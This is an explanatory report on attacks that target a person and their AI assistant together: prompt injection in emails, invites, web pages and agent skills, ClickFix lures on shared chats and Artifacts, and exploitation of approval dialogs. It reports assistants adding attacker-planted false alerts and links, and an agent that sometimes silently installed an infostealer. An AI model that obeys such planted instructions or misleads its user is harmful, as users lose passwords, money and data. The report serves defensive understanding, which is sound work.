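# Attacks that target a person and their AI assistant as a single system

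## What does it mean to attack a person and their assistant together?

Some attacks on computer users succeed only because the user trusts an AI assistant. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described phishing emails aimed at both the user and the assistant. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, recounts two of the cases. In one, the person received a locked attachment and its password, while the AI tool that summarizes the inbox received hidden instructions about how to present the message. In the other, hidden text told the tool to list changing a vendor's payment details as a priority task in its summary. An employee who made the change could have sent the company's money to the attacker. These were attempts, and it isn't clear whether anyone paid.

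Fraud with changed bank details is much older than AI assistants. A criminal breaks into a supplier's or an executive's email account, or imitates one, and asks for payments to go to a new account. According to Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre already counts this among the most common threats to small businesses. The emails that Barracuda found can also deliver the request through the employee's AI assistant. An employee can rightly ignore the email, then see the same request an hour later in a to-do list that the assistant wrote.

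### The terms

An assistant is an AI system that answers a person's questions or carries out tasks for them. An agent is an assistant that can act through tools, for example to run commands, edit files or send email. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance for software developers, defines an agent more broadly, as software that perceives its environment, reasons about it and takes actions on its own to reach an objective. The tools matter most for security. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a review of 66 studies of attacks on agents, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) point out that a language model without tools can change little outside itself. Many of its failures only produce bad text on a screen, unless another program or a person acts on that text. An attacker who targets a person and their assistant together relies on the person to act on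 it.

The hidden text in the vendor email is an indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material an assistant reads, such as a web page or email, that the assistant then follows. This can work because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and can't reliably tell them apart. Arntz notes that whether the model receives the hidden instructions at all depends on how the particular tool extracts and prepares the email.

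The terms "lure" and "payload" come from the older study of fraud and malware. The lure is the story or page that persuades a person to take the step the attacker needs. The payload is the harmful command, file or instruction that the lure delivers. In the vendor case, the lure is the urgent task in the summary, and the payload is the instruction to pay into a different account.

Models make mistakes and attackers can steer them, so developers of agents usually keep a human in the loop, which means that certain actions need a person's decision before they go ahead. The person normally decides in an approval dialog, a message in which the agent asks them to allow or refuse an action. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in production use as of April 2026. All of them kept a person in the security loop in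 some form, and none let a model alone decide whether an action was safe. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent was running, and the other six relied on rules that the user writes or on limits that the user sets on folders, services and networks.

### The loop, and where an attacker can get in

A person and their assistant can be viewed as one system that outside material enters and actions come out of. The assistant receives emails, web pages, documents and tool results, then gives the person an answer, a summary, a recommendation or an approval dialog. The person then pastes a command, clicks a button or changes a bank record, which affects the computer or the bank. A plain chat assistant cannot run anything itself, so the person has to carry out the action, whereas an agent can carry it out with the person's permission.

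The flow also returns to the assistant, which later reads the changed file and whatever the person says next. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025) gives the example of a car with several cooperating AI agents. A personal agent talks with the user and, through its framing or its confidence, shifts what the user asks for. It then records the request as the user's own wish and sends it to the agent that plans the driving. The plan can pass the system's review because it matches what the user explicitly said. Nothing in the record shows that the wish came partly from the software, or from an outsider steering the software's messages.

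An attacker can enter this loop by using the assistant's name, without tampering with the assistant itself. The security company Kaspersky (2025) found that criminals had bought search ads that led Mac users to a fake installation guide on the real ChatGPT website. The guide was a shared chat, a conversation that its author has made public at a link on the assistant's own site. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a similar trick, in which the creators of a custom chatbot passed it off as a new official model. In both cases, a person who checked the web address would have seen the real ChatGPT address.

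An attacker can also corrupt the assistant's output. The vendor email does this with an injection, but the attack doesn't require an agent with access to the victim's mail. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) describes chatbots and search engines sending consumers to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks. The person asks for a company's phone number, gets the criminal's, and calls it of their own accord. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agent-mediated deception" for attacks in which a compromised agent misleads the person it works for. One of its examples is a hidden note in a job applicant's CV that biases an assistant's advice on whom to hire.

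Users can also introduce hostile instructions themselves. Many agents accept skills, which are packages of instructions that a user installs to teach the agent a new kind of task. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) assumes that the agent's developer is honest, the computer is uncompromised, and the attacker is the author of a skill. Once the user installs the skill, the attacker has nothing more to do, and the payload stays dormant until the agent invokes it. Since the 1980s, security researchers have called this kind of failure a "confused deputy", meaning that someone else influences how a program uses its legitimate authority. The attacker doesn't need to bypass any permissions because the user has already granted enough of them.

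The remaining point of attack is the approval itself. A person may allow an action they haven't understood, or the approval dialog may describe something other than what will run, which is a failure of what security designers call consent integrity. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" among the main risks and gives the example of polished, confident explanations that led human operators to approve harmful actions.

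Attackers can combine these routes. For example, they can use a borrowed name to get a person to install a skill, or a corrupted summary to make them readier to click approve. Researchers seem to have tested the human part of the loop less than the rest, though the evidence for that is limited. Baek and colleagues looked closely at 22 attack studies that had released code, data or other materials. They found that most of the work was on prompt injection, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safety rules), poisoned memory and attacks through tools, with less on human oversight of agents. They say this describes their selection, not the whole field.

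### How this differs from phishing, and from injection that needs nobody's help

In ordinary phishing, a stranger sends the person an unsolicited message, and most people who use email at work have learned to be at least a little wary of such messages. Li and colleagues argue that people are in a different state of mind when they work with an agent. They have handed over a task and are waiting for the result, so they ask whether it is done when they should ask whether it is safe. Li and colleagues also point out that a phisher has to deceive the person directly, whereas here the attacker first deceives the agent, which then delivers a message that fits the person's work and comes from a source they chose. Much of the remaining risk comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little checking.

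Criminals were using trusted voices to defraud companies by email long before anyone had an AI assistant. Some broke into a supplier's real email account and wrote from there. With an inbox assistant, the attacker doesn't have to break into an account. The assistant reads whatever arrives, so anyone who can send an email can try to influence what it says. Its summary also leaves out some of the things people use to spot a fake, such as an odd sender address or a clumsy greeting. Arntz quotes Apollo Raines, a developer of AI code review software, as saying that people have learned to distrust the email but "haven't learned to distrust their AI assistant".

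In other injections, the person has no part to play. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts turned an assistant into a silent channel for stealing data. They list it under "Agent Goal Hijack", separately from the entry on human trust. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) describes experiments of the same type, in which people triggered a compromise of the whole system merely by using an agent for its intended purpose. The attacker did not need elaborate social engineering because the agent carried out the attack by itself.

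The distinction matters because the defences differ. Training people to read approval dialogs does nothing against EchoLeak, which required no decision from the user. Taking away an assistant's power to act does little against the vendor email, because the employee makes the change by hand. A rough test is to imagine that the person trusts the assistant no more than a stranger. The fake installation guide and the false payment task would then mostly fail, while EchoLeak would work as well as before.

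By the same test, several problems that often appear in the same news stories are not attacks of this kind. When a criminal uses AI to write better phishing emails, the victim's trust in their own assistant plays no part. A user who talks their own assistant out of its safety rules isn't deceived about anything. An assistant that invents a fact can do real damage with no attacker involved. So can an agent that goes wrong without outside interference, which OWASP lists separately as "Rogue Agents".

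### Why two safeguards can be worth little more than one

A company that uses an inbox assistant might reason that it has two layers of protection. The model resists most injections, and an employee looks at whatever gets through. How much the second layer adds depends on a quantity that is easy to get wrong:

probability of harm = probability that the injection succeeds × probability that the person misses the bad request, given that the injection succeeded

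Suppose, using invented numbers, that injection succeeds 5% of the time and a person misses 30% of bad requests. If the two failures are independent, the chance of harm is 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%. Out of 10,000 hostile emails, 500 would put a false task in a summary. The employees would catch 350 of those, and the other 150 would end in a payment to the attacker.

Now suppose the person misses 95% of bad requests when the assistant vouches for them. The chance of harm becomes 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, or 4.75%. The same 500 false tasks appear, but the employees catch only 25 and 475 payments go out. Harm has more than tripled, although the model resists injection as well as before and the employees are no worse at spotting an ordinary fake. With no human check the chance of harm would be 5%, so the employees' checks now reduce it by only a quarter of a percentage point.

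The mistake is using the 30%. A company could get that number in good faith, for instance by sending its staff fake phishing emails and counting who falls for them, but that measures how often strangers fool people. Pooling all the bad requests doesn't help much either. If one in ten came through the assistant and the rest came directly, the overall miss rate would be 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.365. A manager who saw 36.5% on a chart would have little reason to suspect that staff miss nearly all the bad requests that come through the assistant.

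The 95% figure is probably not very far-fetched. When Li and colleagues had 303 people work with compromised agents, only 8.6% of those who had seen nothing stronger than a static disclaimer sensed that something was off, and 2.7% of participants correctly identified the attack. These figures don't translate directly into a miss rate for approvals, because noticing an oddity when a researcher asks about it afterwards differs from refusing a payment.

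The two safeguards fail together because the person's evidence comes from the assistant. To judge the payment request, the employee wants to know who is asking, why it is urgent and whether the details fit, and gets all of this from the assistant's summary. An injection that fails leaves the summary accurate, so the employee has a false request to catch only when one succeeds. The same injected text can then also add reasons to believe the request.

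The human check becomes independent again when it uses evidence that the attacker's text hasn't affected. For example, the employee could phone the vendor on the number in the signed contract. Asking the assistant for the number would make the check dependent again, as happened to the people in the Globes report who reached fake call centres. According to Dynamic Business, the Australian Cyber Security Centre says that criminals target small firms partly because their payment approvals often rely on trust and email, without a separate check of this kind.

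Adding a second model to check the first has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues call it a circular dependency, since an injection that works on the agent may also work on the model that judges it. Baek and colleagues similarly point out that when agents in a group fail together, their agreement can look like a consensus among independent members. A person at least can't be controlled by invisible text. A person also knows some things that no assistant told them, and Wang and colleagues want to keep people involved in large part because only the user knows what the user wanted.

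How much that knowledge helps depends on the task. An accounts clerk may well remember that the vendor changed banks last spring and has no reason to change again. But when an agent proposes an unfamiliar command, the same clerk may have only the agent's explanation to judge it by.

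## How do criminals use trusted assistants to get people to run malicious commands?

People had trouble judging unfamiliar commands long before agents began proposing them. ClickFix attacks exploit this by using a fake fix, check or installation guide to get people to run a harmful command themselves. A web page might show a made-up browser error, or a test to prove that the visitor is human. The page then gives instructions to copy a line of text and paste it into Terminal on a Mac, or into PowerShell or the Run box on Windows, all of which run typed commands. The line usually downloads a program from the attacker's server and starts it.

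Since late 2025, criminals have been publishing instructions like these on the real websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. They use features that let any user publish a conversation, a small web page or a customized chatbot, so their text appears under a name that readers trust.

### Why attackers want the victim to run the command

Email filters look for harmful attachments and links, web filters look for sites with a bad reputation, and browsers warn about dangerous downloads. A ClickFix page can get past these defenses because it may contain only text, and the user runs the malicious command outside the browser, in a tool that came with the computer. Huntress, a company that monitors its customers' computers for intrusions, writes in *ClickFix Won't Die. Neither Will Matanbuchus* that the user becomes the delivery mechanism and email security has nothing to inspect.

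The user's own caution often fails too. Many people know not to open a strange file, but Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025) points out that pasting a line of text doesn't look like opening a file.

Attackers also try to hide what happens after the victim pastes the command. In October 2026, iTnews' *Microsoft spots new twist on ClickFix "cache smuggling"* described a variant in which the malware is already in the browser's temporary files. The pasted command finds it by its size, so a filter that checks for new downloads when the command runs may not detect any.

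Sometimes the attacker causes a real problem that the victim then wants to fix. Microsoft's *ClickFix variant CrashFix deploying Python RAT trojan* (2026) describes attackers who made the browser malfunction and then offered a repair. If the computer belonged to a company network, they installed an extra backdoor, presumably because a company is worth more to them than a home user.

Researchers have tracked ClickFix since 2024, according to *Crypto hackers exploit ClickFix via fake venture capital outreach* (Poddar, 2026), an article about criminals who posed as investors on LinkedIn and invited people to fake video calls. By 2025 Huntress ranked it among the most common ways intruders get in, and both ordinary criminals and state-backed hackers used it. Microsoft's *Think before you ClickFix* (2025) follows one campaign that began with Portuguese organisations in government, finance and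 transport and later appeared in Switzerland, Luxembourg, France, Hungary and Mexico. These reports come from security companies describing what they see among their own customers. They show that ClickFix is common and international, but not how many people paste a harmful command in a year.

### Shared chats that pose as help

The fake guide that Kaspersky found was for the Mac version of Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. When people searched Google for the new browser, the top sponsored link could have a plausible title and a chatgpt.com address. The attackers had prompted ChatGPT until it produced the guide they wanted, then cleaned up the earlier part of the conversation before making it public. The guide was neatly formatted and looked like it belonged on the site.

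The pasted command installed AMOS, an infostealer, which is malware that collects passwords, browser sessions, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It kept asking for the Mac's password until the user typed the right one. AMOS also copied documents and notes, took data from Telegram, and left a backdoor that let the attackers control the computer later.

The victim doesn't have to be interested in AI. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* describes a Mac user who searched in December 2025 for a way to clear disk space. Attackers had written conversations on the real ChatGPT and Grok sites and pushed them up the search rankings, so they appeared high in the user's results. The advice seemed plausible and ended with commands that installed AMOS. The assistant itself didn't advise the user, unlike in attacks that get someone's assistant to recommend a bad download.

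In spring 2026 a larger campaign targeted software developers. Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* covers it from 8 April to 14 June. The attackers bought Google ads aimed at people looking for AI programming tools, and at first sent them to fake download pages on GitLab Pages, a free hosting service. They used the names of several products, including Claude Code, ChatGPT Codex, Perplexity and Cursor, but Claude was their main lure throughout. On 6 May the ads began leading to shared chats on the real claude.ai, and these were the only destinations Trend Micro saw in the last wave, which began on 21 May.

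Some of these chats appeared to come from "Apple Support". The reader saw a Google ad, Anthropic's real website and Apple's name, all of which made the instructions seem trustworthy. The command installed MacSync, an infostealer that took browser logins and cookies, wallet files and SSH keys, which developers use to log in to other computers. A developer's keys may also give the attacker access to their employer's servers.

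Other researchers found the same trick. TechRepublic's *Mac Users Warned Over Fake Claude Install Instructions* credits the security engineer Berk Albayrak with first flagging one of the chats. The security company Zscaler named its finding "ClaudeFix", and it-daily's *Malware Attacks Target Developers* identifies the targets as developers and IT professionals.

Huntress' *How a Google Search for Claude Led to MacSync* describes one infection from July 2026. A customer searched for how to install Claude on a Mac, clicked the sponsored result and pasted a command from a shared chat. The customer shut the computer down when things started to look wrong. Huntress recovered the malware from the attackers' server and found that it could also replace cryptocurrency wallet apps with altered copies that ask for the wallet's recovery phrase. Anyone who has the phrase controls the wallets made from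 it, and the owner can't revoke the phrase the way they could change a stolen password.

### Pages that pose as the assistant itself

A shared chat looks like a chat, so a visitor may recognize it as someone else's conversation. *LLMShare* (Maharaj, 2026) describes how attackers got around this in May 2026 with a public ChatGPT link that opened a fake outage notice. Maharaj works for Push Security, which makes a browser security tool. The attackers used ChatGPT's ability to display the result of code, so the notice filled the window like a real message from OpenAI. It told visitors to download the desktop app to continue.

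The targets were people who had searched for ChatGPT by name, sometimes with a typo, and clicked an ad. The download button took them to a copy of OpenAI's download page on an unrelated site. The program there posed as the ChatGPT desktop app, and antivirus scanners flagged it as malicious. Maharaj doesn't say what it stole. A warning from Azerbaijan's government cybersecurity team, *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), describes the same fake notice.

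This attack is not strictly ClickFix, because the victim downloads a program instead of pasting a command. The same is true of an attack that Huntress reported in July 2026. People who searched Bing for Claude's desktop app found a page on the real claude.ai that imitated the official download page. The page was an Artifact, a small web page that Claude generates and any user can publish. The download installed SectopRAT, a remote access trojan (malware that lets an attacker control the computer).

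"Plus 5.6", a custom GPT from September 2026, combined a page on the assistant's site with an ordinary ClickFix lure. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user has set up with their own instructions. Palmer (2026) reports in *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* that people who had searched Google for ChatGPT reached "Plus 5.6" through a sponsored result. When they tried to use it, the chatbot told them that the service had limited availability and gave them a link to a "backup domain". The link opened a page on Google Sites, Google's free website builder. The page imitated the check that the internet company Cloudflare uses to confirm that visitors are human, and asked them to paste a command.

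The command led to a remote access trojan that could record through the computer's microphone and camera, copy data and install more malware. The attackers launched it through a genuine program digitally signed by Canon, and in a later wave through one signed by the software company Stardock. The victim had already seen the names of Google, ChatGPT and Cloudflare before running the command, so the attack used trusted names both to reach the person and to start the malware.

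### When the attackers go on to use an agent

In these campaigns, the attackers no longer needed the assistant once the victim had pasted the command or downloaded the program. *ClickFix campaign targets crypto users with AI coding agent* (Patil and Robielos, 2026) describes a case from Microsoft in December 2026 in which attackers went further by abusing a legitimate AI coding agent to steal data. The campaign targeted cryptocurrency users and also put a malicious extension in the victim's browser.

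Criminals probably use the agent because stealing looks much like its normal work. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and contacts outside services all day, so a programmer couldn't use security software that treated this as suspicious. The agent is then another confused deputy, like one that runs a hostile skill. Asking the user to approve the agent's actions may not help much once malware is running under the user's account, because the malware can often change the settings of the user's other programs.

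### Why checking the web address no longer helps

When anyone can publish on a site, visitors can learn very little from its web address about who wrote a page. Criminals exploited this well before they turned to assistants, and Kaspersky lists earlier abuse of Dropbox, Google Docs, Google Forms and GitHub. Maharaj mentions another case, in which attackers used a flaw in publishing software to plant ClickFix pages on more than 700 legitimate websites, including parts of the Harvard and Oxford sites.

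The standard advice on phishing has long been to check the address, and this still makes sense against ordinary phishing. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes a campaign that sent as many as 100,000 emails in a single day, in which messages with the sender name "ChatGPT" asked people to update their payment details and linked to phishing pages that collected card numbers. Someone who checked the sender's full address and the link had a fair chance of spotting the fraud. The same checks would not expose a malicious shared chat, because it has the correct address and a valid security certificate.

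Automatic filters have the same difficulty. They rate chatgpt.com and claude.ai as safe because the sites are generally safe, and a company whose staff use ChatGPT can't reasonably block it. The fake download page Maharaj found also showed a harmless business website to an automated scanner, while people with ordinary browsers saw the copy of OpenAI's page.

An expert can still learn something from the web address. Links to shared chats have a recognizable form, and in the fake outage case the visitor ended up on an unrelated site before downloading anything. Someone who checked the address again at that point could have stopped, but visitors had just come from the real ChatGPT site, and few people check an address twice. The shared Claude chats contained the command themselves, so there was no later page to check.

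### Why a pasted command seems normal

Until recently, most people who didn't write software had no reason to open Terminal. Maharaj argues that AI tools have changed this. Several popular tools are installed by pasting a command into Terminal, and people who want to try them follow the instructions without the experience to tell a legitimate command from a harmful one. He calls fake installation guides "InstallFix" attacks and considers them a type of ClickFix attack.

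Trend Micro instead thinks the attackers chose developers because people with technical skill work with commands all the time and don't find them suspicious. Both explanations can be true, because a beginner may have nothing to compare the fake instruction with, while a developer has seen hundreds of genuine ones that look much the same. TechRepublic also notes that the usual warning signs are missing, such as a strange pop-up or a misspelled copy of a website.

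Reading the command doesn't necessarily help either. In the Claude chats, the attackers had encoded part of the command, so the web address it contacted looked like random characters. An expert can decode that in a few seconds, but only if they think to. In Huntress' account of the July infection, one of the company's own analysts admits to pasting installation commands without reading them when he is tired and wants to finish the setup.

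The timing also helps the attacker, because someone who searches for an installation guide has already decided to install something, and the fake guide offers what they asked for. According to Maharaj, Push Security's own data shows that people reach four out of five ClickFix attacks through search results rather than email.

### How many people have these attacks harmed?

The published numbers count different things, and it's easy to read them all as victims.

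| Case | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ads for AI tools and Mac utilities, April to June 2026 (Trend Micro) | about 2,530 | Visits to malicious pages |
| The part of that campaign on claude.ai | about 626 | Visits to shared chats |
| Fake Claude desktop page, July 2026 (Huntress) | more than 29 | Organisations that the campaign hit |
| "Plus 5.6", September 2026 (Palmer) | at least 40 | Incidents linked to the Google Sites page |
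| Shared Claude chat, July 2026 (Huntress) | 1 | Infection that analysts traced from the search to the theft |

Trend Micro reports more than 2,000 victims, but its weekly figures, which add up to the 2,530 in the table, count "traffic hits". A hit means that someone's browser opened the page. If one visitor in a hundred pasted the command, the campaign infected about 25 computers, and if one in ten did, it infected about 250. We can't tell from the data which is closer. The attackers kept paying for ads for over two months, so they were probably getting some return.

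Palmer gives at least 40 infections related to the "Plus 5.6" campaign, but not all of them are known to have started with the fake ChatGPT. *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* (Zorz, 2026) quotes Huntress more exactly: all 40 incidents came from the same Google Sites page, and the company had confirmed that two of them came through a custom GPT. The other victims may have reached the page in some other way.

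These numbers are small beside the 100,000 emails that Microsoft saw in a day. They're also minimums, since each company sees only its own customers or the pages it monitors, and a home user with a stolen wallet may never appear in anyone's data. The harm per victim can be large. Huntress' *Someone's Hands Are on Your Keyboard Then Your Whole Network* describes an intrusion that began with a pasted command, after which an attacker was soon working by hand inside the victim's network.

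### What the platforms can do

Companies that let users publish pages usually label those pages. ChatGPT's shared chats had a line at the top identifying the page as a copy of a conversation with an anonymous user, and Anthropic's Artifacts had the notice "Content is user-generated and unverified". The campaigns still worked on some people. Researchers only hear about those who ignored the label, though, and a larger number may have read it and left. Nobody has published a comparison of pages with and without such labels.

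The attackers' choice of display name seems to have helped them. Anthropic's shared chats show the sharer's name, which in this case was "Apple Support". According to TechRadar's *Experts warn this fake Claude install guide*, the notice meant to warn readers repeated that name. A reader could easily have thought Anthropic was confirming that Apple had written the guide. Stopping users from naming themselves after well-known companies would be an easy improvement.

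Takedowns have a clearer but mixed record. The platforms acted on reports. Trend Micro says that Anthropic banned the accounts responsible and disabled the chats, and OpenAI had removed "Plus 5.6" by 25 September. The attackers soon made and advertised another custom GPT. When Zorz checked at the end of the month, the replacement was still online but no longer led to the malicious page. Anthropic also removed the fake desktop page, but Huntress kept seeing infections through August from the outside site where that page had sent people.

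The attackers expect to lose pages. In the last wave that Trend Micro recorded, 337 visits were spread over at least 61 shared chats, an average of at most five or six each. Removing one reported chat would have done little to disrupt the campaign. *ClickFix Moves into the Browser to Steal Cryptocurrency* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a ClickFix campaign outside the AI platforms that came back within about a week of being reported. Banning accounts presumably disrupts attackers more than removing a link does, but the July infection from a shared Claude chat shows that bans didn't end the method.

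Trend Micro suggests that Anthropic look for shared chats that contain commands or download instructions and get visitors from paid ads. This seems more promising than waiting for reports, because few honest users have reason to advertise a chat with an installation command in it. Anthropic told Trend Micro that it was adding further protections to the sharing feature, but there are no results yet.

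Google could also refuse ads that lead to shared chats, or examine them more closely. Checking advertisers' identities may achieve less. TechRadar's *Some Mac users think they're installing OpenAI Codex* describes an August 2026 campaign that ran on stolen Google Ads accounts, whose real owners would have passed any such check. Outsiders also have trouble finding the ads. Neither Push Security nor Trend Micro could reliably get them to appear, and Maharaj thinks the attackers show them only in certain places or at certain times.

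Stopping the ads cuts off the supply of visitors, even if the malicious page stays up. Moonlock's *Hackers are using shared Claude chats to drop malware* found that the ads were apparently gone while the chats were still up. This approach doesn't stop attacks that reach people through ordinary search results, as the fake disk-space advice of December 2025 did.

### What operating systems and employers can do

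An operating system can warn people, or refuse to continue, when they paste a command into Terminal. The warning comes before anything has run, and it appears no matter which website the command came from. Neither Huntress nor Trend Micro reports whether any of the Mac victims saw such a warning, so we can't tell from their cases how well it works.

In the July infection, macOS later asked the user whether to allow access to the whole disk. The malware also needed the user's password. When Huntress presented the case, people in the audience suggested that users click "Allow" because they are tired of such requests, and one pointed out that his own company's legitimate software makes the same kind of request. The fake Atlas guide told readers to grant whatever permissions the Mac asked for. A guide could prepare readers for a paste warning in the same way.

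A paste warning also covers only pasted commands. The fake outage notice and the fake Claude desktop page offered downloads, and the campaign that Mascellino describes worked inside the browser. If pasting into Terminal became much harder, attackers could use these other methods instead.

Employers can do more, because they control the computers. Zorz recommends removing the Run box for ordinary users and restricting PowerShell. Huntress also recommends blocking scripts that come from the clipboard and allowing only approved programs to run. These measures are sensible for an accounts department, where few people need a command line, but developers do need one, and they were the main targets of the Claude campaign. A list of approved programs must also account for cases like "Plus 5.6", in which the malicious code ran through a program genuinely signed by Canon.

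These restrictions are supported mostly by reasoning. None of the companies that recommend them reports infection rates with and without them, and most also sell security products. There is some case evidence on detection after someone pastes the malicious command. In the hands-on intrusion that Huntress describes, Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, caught the attacker's tools several times, but the attacker kept trying other methods and eventually shut Defender down. The detections gave the defenders time, which helps a lot if somebody is watching the alerts and can disconnect the computer.

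Defenders also have to detect harmful programs by what they do. Each copy of the first MacSync script is slightly different, so a list of known harmful files won't include the next one. Huntress recommends watching instead for a download command together with encoded text.

### Does the usual advice help?

The most common advice, never to paste a command from a website, is right for checks that a visitor is human, since no real check requires it, but wrong for installing software. The makers of genuine tools publish commands to paste, and a developer who has installed dozens of these tools will rightly ignore the rule. Trend Micro tells users to be suspicious of pasted installation commands and also to install developer tools through official package managers, which people mostly operate by typing commands.

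Kaspersky advises people never to follow a guide they didn't ask for, but most of the victims here had searched for one.

A more useful rule is to judge a command by where it comes from. Trend Micro's advice to go directly to the maker's website, rather than through a search ad, would have kept people away from nearly all the pages in these campaigns. Like phoning a vendor on the number in the signed contract, it works because the attacker has no influence over the route. Huntress suggests an ad blocker, which does some of this automatically. Nobody has measured how many people follow either piece of advice, or keep following it when they're in a hurry.

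Kaspersky and Huntress also suggest asking an AI assistant what a command does before running it. Kaspersky gave the fake Atlas instructions to ChatGPT, which answered that following them wasn't safe. That is a single demonstration, and attackers can write text meant to mislead an assistant as well as a person. Still, asking takes less than a minute and can reveal what the encoding hides. Asking in a plain chat is safer than asking an agent, which might be able to run the command.

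## How can a person's own assistant be made to mislead them?

Asking an assistant about a suspicious command only helps if the answer is true. In the shared-chat campaigns, victims read pages that criminals had published on an assistant's website, and their own assistants played no part. But an attacker can also make a person's own assistant give false answers by planting instructions in something it reads, or by putting false information on the websites it uses for recommendations. An attacker can also imitate the assistant by putting a fake copy of it on the person's screen.

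Criminals already plant false information for assistants to find, and people have lost money because of it. Most of the evidence on planted instructions and fake panels comes from researchers' demonstrations, although criminals have begun to use parts of both techniques.

### False alerts in summaries

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a demonstrated attack on Gemini, Google's assistant. A researcher submitted it to 0DIN, a Mozilla program that rewards people for finding flaws in AI systems. An email contained instructions that its recipient couldn't see. When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email", Gemini added a false warning to its summary, saying that someone had stolen the recipient's Gmail password and giving a phone number that, in a real attack, a fraudster would answer. The email needed no link or attachment, so a spam filter had little to detect.

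Google said at the time that it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of real attacks using this method (TechBriefly, 2025). That reassurance is out of date for inbox assistants in general, because the vendor emails that Barracuda described in October 2026 were real attempts to do much the same thing.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair planted instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025). They tested Gemini's web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant, and described 14 attacks. Several of the attacks, including one that opened the windows of a smart home, only required the user to ask an ordinary question.

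The phishing result is more modest. The user asked about upcoming meetings, so the assistant read the title of an invitation from the attacker. When the user thanked it, the assistant recommended a project on the fundraising site Kickstarter, with a clickable link. The researchers argue that the same method could deliver a link to a fake login page, and that people would trust it more than a link in a text message. This is likely, but they tested only the harmless link, and only on their own accounts.

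The paper rates each attack's risk by its likely harm and practicality. Phishing got the worst rating for harm to privacy because people may hand over passwords and card numbers. It scored lower than the other attacks for practicality because the victim has to open a page and type in details. Phishing's overall rating was "very high", one step below "critical". Ten of the 14 attacks (71%) were rated "high" or worse, though the paper gives the figure as 73%.

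Nassi and colleagues estimate that a set of defences would lower the rating for phishing to "medium". They rescored the attack on the assumption that an attacker would then need expert skills, a cluster of powerful computers and months of preparation. They didn't run the attacks again with the defences in place.

Google received the findings in February 2025 and asked for 90 days to respond. In its statement, it calls the techniques "theoretical", though the researchers had filmed them working on its live products. Google added more confirmations before sensitive actions, stricter handling of suspicious links, and classifiers to detect injected instructions. It says it reran the original attacks with many variations and that the defences blocked them.

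Only some of these changes help against phishing. Asking the user for confirmation can stop an assistant from opening a window, but users don't approve the text of an answer before they read it, so protection against a false alert has to come from the link handling and the classifiers.

In March 2026 the security company Permiso showed that Microsoft's Copilot had a similar weakness. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* compares three places where a person can ask Copilot to summarize an email: a button in Outlook, a chat pane beside the message, and the Teams app. In the simplest test, Copilot detected the text the attacker had planted and refused to summarize the email. Longer and more businesslike emails worked better for the attacker, especially in Teams, where Copilot tended to write a normal summary and then add the attacker's text. A person who gets a refusal in Outlook may well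 try again in Teams, probably without knowing that the two behave differently.

Microsoft reproduced the problem within a week and finished rolling out a fix on 11 March. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists the flaw as not exploited, so this too was a demonstration. Its severity score is 7.1 out of 10, mostly because it could leak data, and the false alert itself adds little to the score. Permiso had also got Copilot to look up recent Teams messages and put them into the attacker's link, so that one click could send them out.

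Two months later, Permiso's *ChatGPhish* demonstrated the method on web pages, so the attacker no longer had to email the victim. Permiso planted text on a GitHub project page and on an ordinary website, then used the Firefox browser to ask ChatGPT for a summary. ChatGPT summarized the page correctly but added a fake notice about a new device on the user's account. The notice included a working link, and nothing showed that it came from the page.

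In another version, ChatGPT displayed a QR code. Someone who scans it opens the link on their phone, where the link checks on their work computer don't protect them. OpenAI first told Permiso that it couldn't reproduce the problem, then marked a revised report as a duplicate of an earlier one. Permiso reports no fix.

### A worked example: the skill that asks for malware

Criminals took the same idea further in early 2026 with the skills they published for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. Trend Micro followed one of these attacks from the skill to the theft.

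The attacker's message started in the skill's instruction file. The file looked ordinary, but its instructions to the agent required another program to be installed first and gave a web address for it. The file itself contained no malware, and VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, labelled it benign.

After the user installed the skill, the agent read the file and visited the address, where it found installation instructions. In Trend Micro's tests, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 recognized the trick and stopped. With GPT-4o, the agent sometimes installed the program silently and sometimes kept prompting the user to install the missing "driver".

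By then the attacker's message had become a request from the user's own agent. The user had asked for a task to be done, and the agent reported that it needed another component to do it. Real software often needs extra components, so the request wouldn't seem strange. The user never saw a stranger's email or a suspicious advert.

The program was AMOS, the infostealer from the fake Atlas guide. A careful user still had several chances to stop. The Mac's security check rejected the program, which had no signature from a registered developer. If the user continued anyway, a fake password prompt appeared. Then came a request to control Finder, the Mac's file manager, though Trend Micro notes that OpenClaw users might already have granted that permission.

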